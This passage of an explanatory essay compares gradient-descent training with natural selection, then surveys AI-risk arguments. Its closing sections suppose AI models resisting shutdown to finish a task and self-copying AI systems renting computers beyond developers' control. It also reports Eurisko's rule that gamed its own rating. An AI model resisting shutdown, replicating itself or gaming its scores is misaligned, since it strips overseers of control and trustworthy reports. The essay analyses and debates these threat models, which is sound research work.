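qᵢ(t + 1) = qᵢ(t) − γ ∂H/∂qᵢ

This is the training rule from the first section with different letters, where H is the loss and γ is the learning rate. They then connect the loss to fitness, φ:

H = −T log φ

T is a positive constant that they call evolutionary temperature. If T is 1, doubling an organism's fitness lowers its loss by about 0.69. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that each step moves the genome by γT times the slope of log fitness. This is the Lande equation with a single number in place of the table of covariances.

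Vanchurin and colleagues count both SGD and genetic algorithms, which breed a population of candidate solutions, as methods that implement selection. They describe all such learning as trial and error, which fits SGD poorly because SGD computes the direction of each step before taking it.

They define natural selection much more narrowly, reserving the term "natural (Darwinian) selection" for the process that begins when systems copy dedicated stores of information, such as genomes. Before that, they suggest, there was only selection for persistence, in which stable structures accumulated because they lasted longer. An ordinary SGD run stores information but makes no competing copies of it, so although they count SGD as selection, it is not natural selection by their definition.

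### How much the theory derives

The theory's most ambitious claim is that replication and natural selection emerge from learning without being assumed. But Vanchurin and colleagues do assume that survival is equivalent to solving an optimization problem, and they choose a model in which the slow variables follow a gradient. They say the existence of a loss then "follows automatically", because every neural network in their framework has one. The proof and models in the previous section started from mutation and reproduction and arrived at a gradient. This theory assumes the gradient, so it cannot count as independent evidence that evolution follows one.

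The meaning of the loss is also unclear. Vanchurin and colleagues first define it as an organism's error in predicting its environment, and then equate it with the negative logarithm of fitness. Together these definitions imply that fitter organisms predict better, but a thicker shell can save a snail from a crab without improving its predictions. Adding a second term to the loss, for how well the organism suits its environment, can account for the shell. But nothing restricts that term, so the formula could fit any fitness function and therefore predicts little.

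Not every population moves steadily down a loss, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. One could let the loss change whenever the population changes, but then a step that lowers the current loss may leave the population no better off once the loss changes.

The argument for replication is even weaker. Vanchurin and colleagues reason that a network gains a computational advantage if its number of information-processing units can vary, and that a system must therefore learn to copy and eliminate them. But a system may have no way to do this, even if it would help. For example, a network with ten units might perform better with twenty, but gradient descent only adjusts the network's existing parameters and can't add units.

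They also try to explain why information flows from DNA to proteins and not back. In their model, an organism predicts its environment by adding up regular cycles, starting with the slowest. For example, it might add a yearly temperature cycle and then a daily one. Information therefore passes from slow variables to fast ones. But the sum is the same in either order, so the direction of flow comes from how they chose to arrange the calculation.

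Vanchurin and colleagues call their work "only an outline" and used no data. For now, it is mainly useful as a set of analogies that someone might turn into testable claims.

### Which algorithm evolution might use

In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) replaces the single learning rate with the covariances of the population, which restores the full Lande equation. He then asks which training algorithm this equation most resembles.

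His answer depends on the noise covariance, κ, which measures how much selection on each gene fluctuates and which genes' fluctuations coincide. In Vanchurin's simplest scheme, a training algorithm's step for a given slope is proportional to κ⁻ᵃ, where a depends on the algorithm. SGD corresponds to a = 0, so noise doesn't affect its step size. Adam roughly corresponds to a = 1/2, and natural gradient descent to a = 1.

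Suppose two genes have the same average slope, but selection on the first fluctuates with a variance of 4 and selection on the second with a variance of 1. If the fluctuations are independent, SGD moves both genes equally far. The Adam-like rule moves the first gene half as far as the second, and natural gradient descent moves it a quarter as far. In a population, the step size depends on how much the gene varies, so each rule predicts a different relation between genetic variation and fluctuations in selection.

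According to Vanchurin, nobody has directly measured κ. Doing so would require following genomes over many generations and separating steady selection from random fluctuations. But biologists have measured genetic covariances, and a few genetic directions account for much of the variation. If evolution used plain SGD, populations would vary equally in every direction. When Vanchurin ranks the directions by variance, the 100th typically has between 1/100 and 1/10,000 of the variance of the first.

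This is evidence against plain SGD, but it isn't decisive because these variances depend on how researchers convert the letters of DNA into numbers. Stretching the scale for one gene increases its variance, so a population that appears to follow SGD on one scale may not on another.

Vanchurin also assumes that some function connects the population's variation to the noise. In a training program, an engineer writes that function. In a population, mutation, mating and past selection shape the variation, but they do not necessarily make it depend on κ. If measurements showed no consistent relation between the variation and κ, evolution would have no learning algorithm in Vanchurin's sense.

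## What training lacks, and what that means for arguments about AI

The main objection to calling training natural selection is that nothing in a training run reproduces. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, reproduce and pass on their differences.
2. An ordinary training run contains no such population.
3. So an ordinary training run is not natural selection.

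The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### Whether persistence is enough

Some accounts drop the first premise and call it selection when some things merely last longer than others. The pebbles on a beach become harder on average because waves grind down soft ones faster, even though pebbles don't reproduce. Vanchurin and colleagues describe selection for persistence, but reserve the term "natural selection" for systems that copy stored information.

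But the beach will never contain a pebble harder than the hardest one it started with. Reproduction removes that limit because a successful variant leaves many descendants, and the next improvement can arise in any of them. In the flask from the first section, a hundred resistant bacteria grew to 1.7 billion. Suppose a second useful mutation arises in one cell in 100 million. The original hundred had about a one-in-a-million chance of containing it, but it probably arises about 17 times among their descendants.

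SGD also builds on earlier improvements, but it does so within a single network, and it keeps each update even when an unusual batch of examples has made the network worse. Weakening the first premise therefore doesn't make the argument apply to ordinary training unless something inside the network persists because of its effects.

### What might be reproducing

The other option is to find a population that the second premise overlooks. There are several candidates.

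| Candidate | Do variants exist side by side? | Do better variants leave more offspring? |
|---|---|---|
| Successive settings of all the parameters | No | No, each has one successor |
| Single parameters | Yes | No, they change but do not multiply |
| Subnetworks | Yes | No, they grow stronger or weaker |
| Sampled outputs | Yes | Only if a similar later output counts as offspring |
| Whole models | Yes, across training runs | Yes, when people copy and modify them |

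The successive parameter settings in training resemble a family line in which every parent has exactly one child, so no variant can leave more offspring than another. In Grimmer's model, these settings can trace one lineage of an imagined population.

Single parameters and subnetworks fit the analogy better if selection requires only persistence, not reproduction. Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the shrinkage is 0.1%, a parameter that the gradient never pushes back up falls to 37% of its value after 1,000 steps, while useful ones keep their size. Groups of parameters can also compete. A network learning arithmetic might contain one group that memorizes answers and another that adds, and training might strengthen the second at the expense of the first. This fits the broad sense of selection fairly well, but there is still only one adding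 group afterwards, because training strengthens the group without copying it.

Within an ordinary run, sampled outputs come closest to a population, because in reinforcement learning several answers exist side by side. But later answers don't descend from earlier ones as offspring descend from parents. If the model produces sixteen answers, the program combines all sixteen into one update, so every one of them influences each later answer. Even the wrong answers have an influence, because the update pushes the model away from them, and an ancestor does not normally influence its descendants by making them unlike itself.

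Whole models easily meet the conditions for natural selection. People download a model whose parameters are public, modify it and publish the result, and others build on the versions they like best. These variants have offspring and pass on their differences. But this selection is among finished models, so it doesn't make the training that produced them a case of natural selection.

### Methods that keep a population

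A few training methods keep several variants. Evolution strategies make many copies of the current network, each with small random changes, and score them all. In a simple version, the average of the copies, weighted by score, becomes the next starting point. Suppose the network has one parameter, two copies have values of 1.9 and 2.1, and the score equals the parameter. The weighted average is then 2.005, up from an unweighted average of 2. The covariance term of the Price equation, which was zero for SGD, accounts for the whole increase. The copies still differ from typical parents, because the program blends them into one network before making the next batch.

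Keeping variants can also change where training ends up. Suppose one setting scores 10 and its close neighbors score 2, while another scores 8 and its neighbors score 7.9. Gradient descent can settle on the first, but an evolution strategy whose copies land on the neighbors will favor the second. A commenter on *Selection for selectability* cites 2018 work by Lehman and colleagues to show that evolution strategies do more than approximate a gradient, and suggests that sensitivity to noise may explain part of the difference.

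Population-based training trains many networks in parallel by gradient descent. Periodically, it replaces a poor network with a copy of a better one and varies the copy's settings, such as its learning rate. If four networks score 60, 70, 80 and 90, replacing the worst with a copy of the best raises the average from 75 to 82.5. If gradient descent then adds 2 points to each network, 7.5 points of the average gain come from selection and 2 from gradient descent. The copying step meets Godfrey-Smith's conditions, although the copies inherit what their parents learned, which animals mostly do not.

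### Direction, rivals and conflict

Backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter in one pass, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. To find the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time, a program would have to run a billion-parameter network about a billion times per step. Buckman sees backpropagation as just a far more efficient way to calculate the update that natural selection makes.

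Natural selection doesn't require blind variation, but the difference may well affect what the two processes produce. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and that selection can add very little information to it per generation. They suggest that genes for real friendliness were a compact way to make our ancestors look friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters on every batch, so a model can store many patterns of friendly conversation without being friendly. This is a plausible guess, but as they acknowledge, biologists have no complete theory of how such traits evolved.

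The loss function used in training is usually fixed, while an organism's fitness often depends on its rivals. A language model's error on a page of text, for example, does not depend on how other models do. Self-play is closer to evolution in this respect. When a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, a strategy that wins at first may lose once the opponent adapts, and training can cycle through the same strategies, as populations sometimes do. But the network does not reproduce, so losing copies do not leave fewer offspring than winning ones.

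Gradient descent has no clear counterpart to sexual recombination, which shuffles genes into new combinations every generation. Shuffling keeps a gene's success from depending on particular other genes, so in the long run the gene spreads mostly by helping to build a fit organism. A technique called dropout has a slightly similar effect because it switches off random units during training, so the remaining units must work in varying combinations.

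Some genes spread even though they harm the organism. In mice, a cluster of genes called the t haplotype poisons sperm that lack it, so more than the usual half of a male carrier's offspring inherit it. A parameter can't gain in this way because it makes no copies, and the gradient adjusts it according to the loss of the whole network. Something similar happened in Eurisko, a 1980s program that wrote and rated its own rules of thumb. One rule got a very high rating by listing itself as the discoverer of other rules. But Eurisko was not a neural network, and its rules could create other rules and list themselves as the discoverers. Researchers have speculated that parts of a neural network might resist being rewritten, but such a part would persist without spreading.

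### The mismatch of levels

Evolution shaped a brain that learns, rather than encoding adult knowledge in the genome. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, therefore compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime rather than to natural selection. In this comparison, natural selection corresponds to choosing a network's architecture, starting parameters and learning rule.

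The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this is basically correct, but that some psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, give lifetime learning a smaller role. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement over the analogy to this older dispute. Comparing evolution to training makes more sense if the genome fixes much of what a person wants than if the genome supplies only a few rewards and a way of learning from them.

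Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined evolution and gradient descent in one simulation. Each network inherited starting parameters, learned by gradient descent, and was then scored. The program bred from the best learners and gave their offspring the parents' starting parameters with small random changes, so, as in most animals, offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

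On a task in which networks had to balance a pole, the evolved networks were no better at first than untrained ones. They balanced it for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, while networks trained by gradient descent alone reached all 1,000. On a second task, matching things such as canaries to their attributes, the evolved networks also performed badly until they were allowed to learn. But they learned much faster, because selection had favored networks that were easy to train over networks that already performed well. A new network needed 1,597 passes through the data, and one with 4,000 generations of evolution behind it needed 148.

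The journal eLife calls the study useful and its evidence incomplete. It is unclear how much of the gain came from selection. The new networks started with parameters between −0.1 and 0.1. Over 4,000 generations, mutations of the size used in the study would typically move a parameter by about 0.6 even if parents were chosen at random. Larger starting values can speed up learning by themselves. Evolving some networks with randomly chosen parents would separate this effect from that of selection.

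### Wanting what training rewards

People who worry about AI often argue that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X. This argument applies to any process that improves behavior in small steps, based on results in the situations that have come up so far, whether or not the process involves reproduction. If two sets of motives lead to the same behavior in those situations, the process may produce either one. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sugar rather than a wish to eat whatever would maximize their number of descendants. Byrnes thinks evolution is a perfectly good example, but that others would work as well.

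A single example can show that an outcome is possible, but it can't show how likely that outcome is. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* offers the dog as a rival example, since breeders, like AI developers, choose both the setting and what to reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and respond more strongly to human faces. But the dog example doesn't establish a probability either, and the essay expresses doubt that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might replace humanity with owners it liked better.

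The essay also sees hope in the fine control that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Gradient descent can give a model a detailed concept of human welfare, which no breeder could write into a genome, and developers can then try to connect that concept to the model's behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that a model can understand friendliness without being friendly. We can learn which happens, and under what training, only by studying trained models. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) likewise complains that the book offers too little evidence for the claim in its title.

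The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects more specifically that each person today learns from scratch in the modern world, rather than growing up among hunter-gatherers and then moving to a world with contraception. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two training runs than like one model before and after its release. Critics answer that the rewards guiding this learning, such as the pleasure of sweetness, evolved in the old environment and misfire in the new one. Both points seem right. If so, the human case is a better example of a badly chosen reward than of a finished model going wrong on new inputs.

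### Whether AI will repeat the human leap

Human abilities took off within a few thousand years, while the brain hardly changed. Some researchers expect AI to make a similar leap, so abrupt that the methods for keeping it safe stop working. They call this the sharp left turn. Showing that evolution and training both work by local improvement isn't enough to support this prediction, because it also depends on what caused the human leap.

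*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives an explanation for the rapid growth of human knowledge that would not apply to AI. What most animals learn is lost when they die. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture saved only a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge could grow roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genome. AI developers have no similar store of lost learning to start saving, since they already put most of their computing power into one large run and keep what the network learns.

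Pope still thought AI could advance quickly, by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expected a smaller jump than the one humans made, and thought researchers could study both routes in advance.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that this history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals learn by copying their parents. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If animals could already pass on a lot, perhaps they lacked something worth passing on, such as the beginnings of a self-sustaining culture. Culture would then be a second evolutionary process running on many brains, and nobody understands its origin well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

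Pope answered that the older channels were saturated, so they gave each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture passes on more and more. Kulveit disagreed because people have taught apes some sign language without altering the apes' brains, which suggests that the limit was not capacity.

Pope's calculation explains why progress was fast once learning began to accumulate, but not why learning accumulated in only one species. It shows that we can't predict a similar leap in AI from the human one alone. His stronger claim, that evolution provides no evidence at all, depends on knowing what caused the human leap, and Kulveit's doubts on that point are reasonable.

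Pope compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other carmakers can learn nothing from its exploding cars. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz asked what to think if that company had also built the world's most functional cars. Pope replied that the causes would still be different.

Reasoning models later reopened the question. They write long chains of intermediate text before answering, and working through such a chain looks a little like learning within a lifetime. But a developer can train the model on the text of the chain, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its parameters from one chain to the next. In *The conscience of AI*, a 2024 Oregon State University profile, Pope put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1% and worried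 more about people using AI for censorship.

### Arguments that need something to reproduce

No network in an ordinary training run leaves more copies by surviving, so the run can't produce a drive to survive in the way evolution did in animals, although some writers expect AI systems to evolve one. Even without natural selection, a model might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task, or because it imitates people who fear death.

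Kulveit's more recent argument, in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), does involve reproduction, specifically the reproduction of ideas. In 1856 a prophecy persuaded many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief died out with the community that held it. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems would not face this limit, since they could harm people without losing their hosts. His harmless early example is a joke about putting glue on pizza, which passed from an old online post to Google's AI, then to a journalist's article, and then to other AI systems.

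This argument requires AI systems to pass ideas on with some variation, but it doesn't require training to be natural selection. One reader pointed out that ideas won't necessarily work against human survival just because they no longer depend on it. Kulveit thinks the more likely danger is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems themselves. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines this. If programs could rent computers and copy themselves, those that made the most copies would become common, even if their developers didn't want them to. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting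 for random mutations. The researchers want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of this kind would be dangerous, but thinks that claims about how near it is are overstated. Müller and his colleagues appeal in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious harm. This principle is a reason to prepare, but not evidence that the danger is close. Rana and Singh propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators measure how far a deployed system, including the software around the model, has acquired the ability to evolve.
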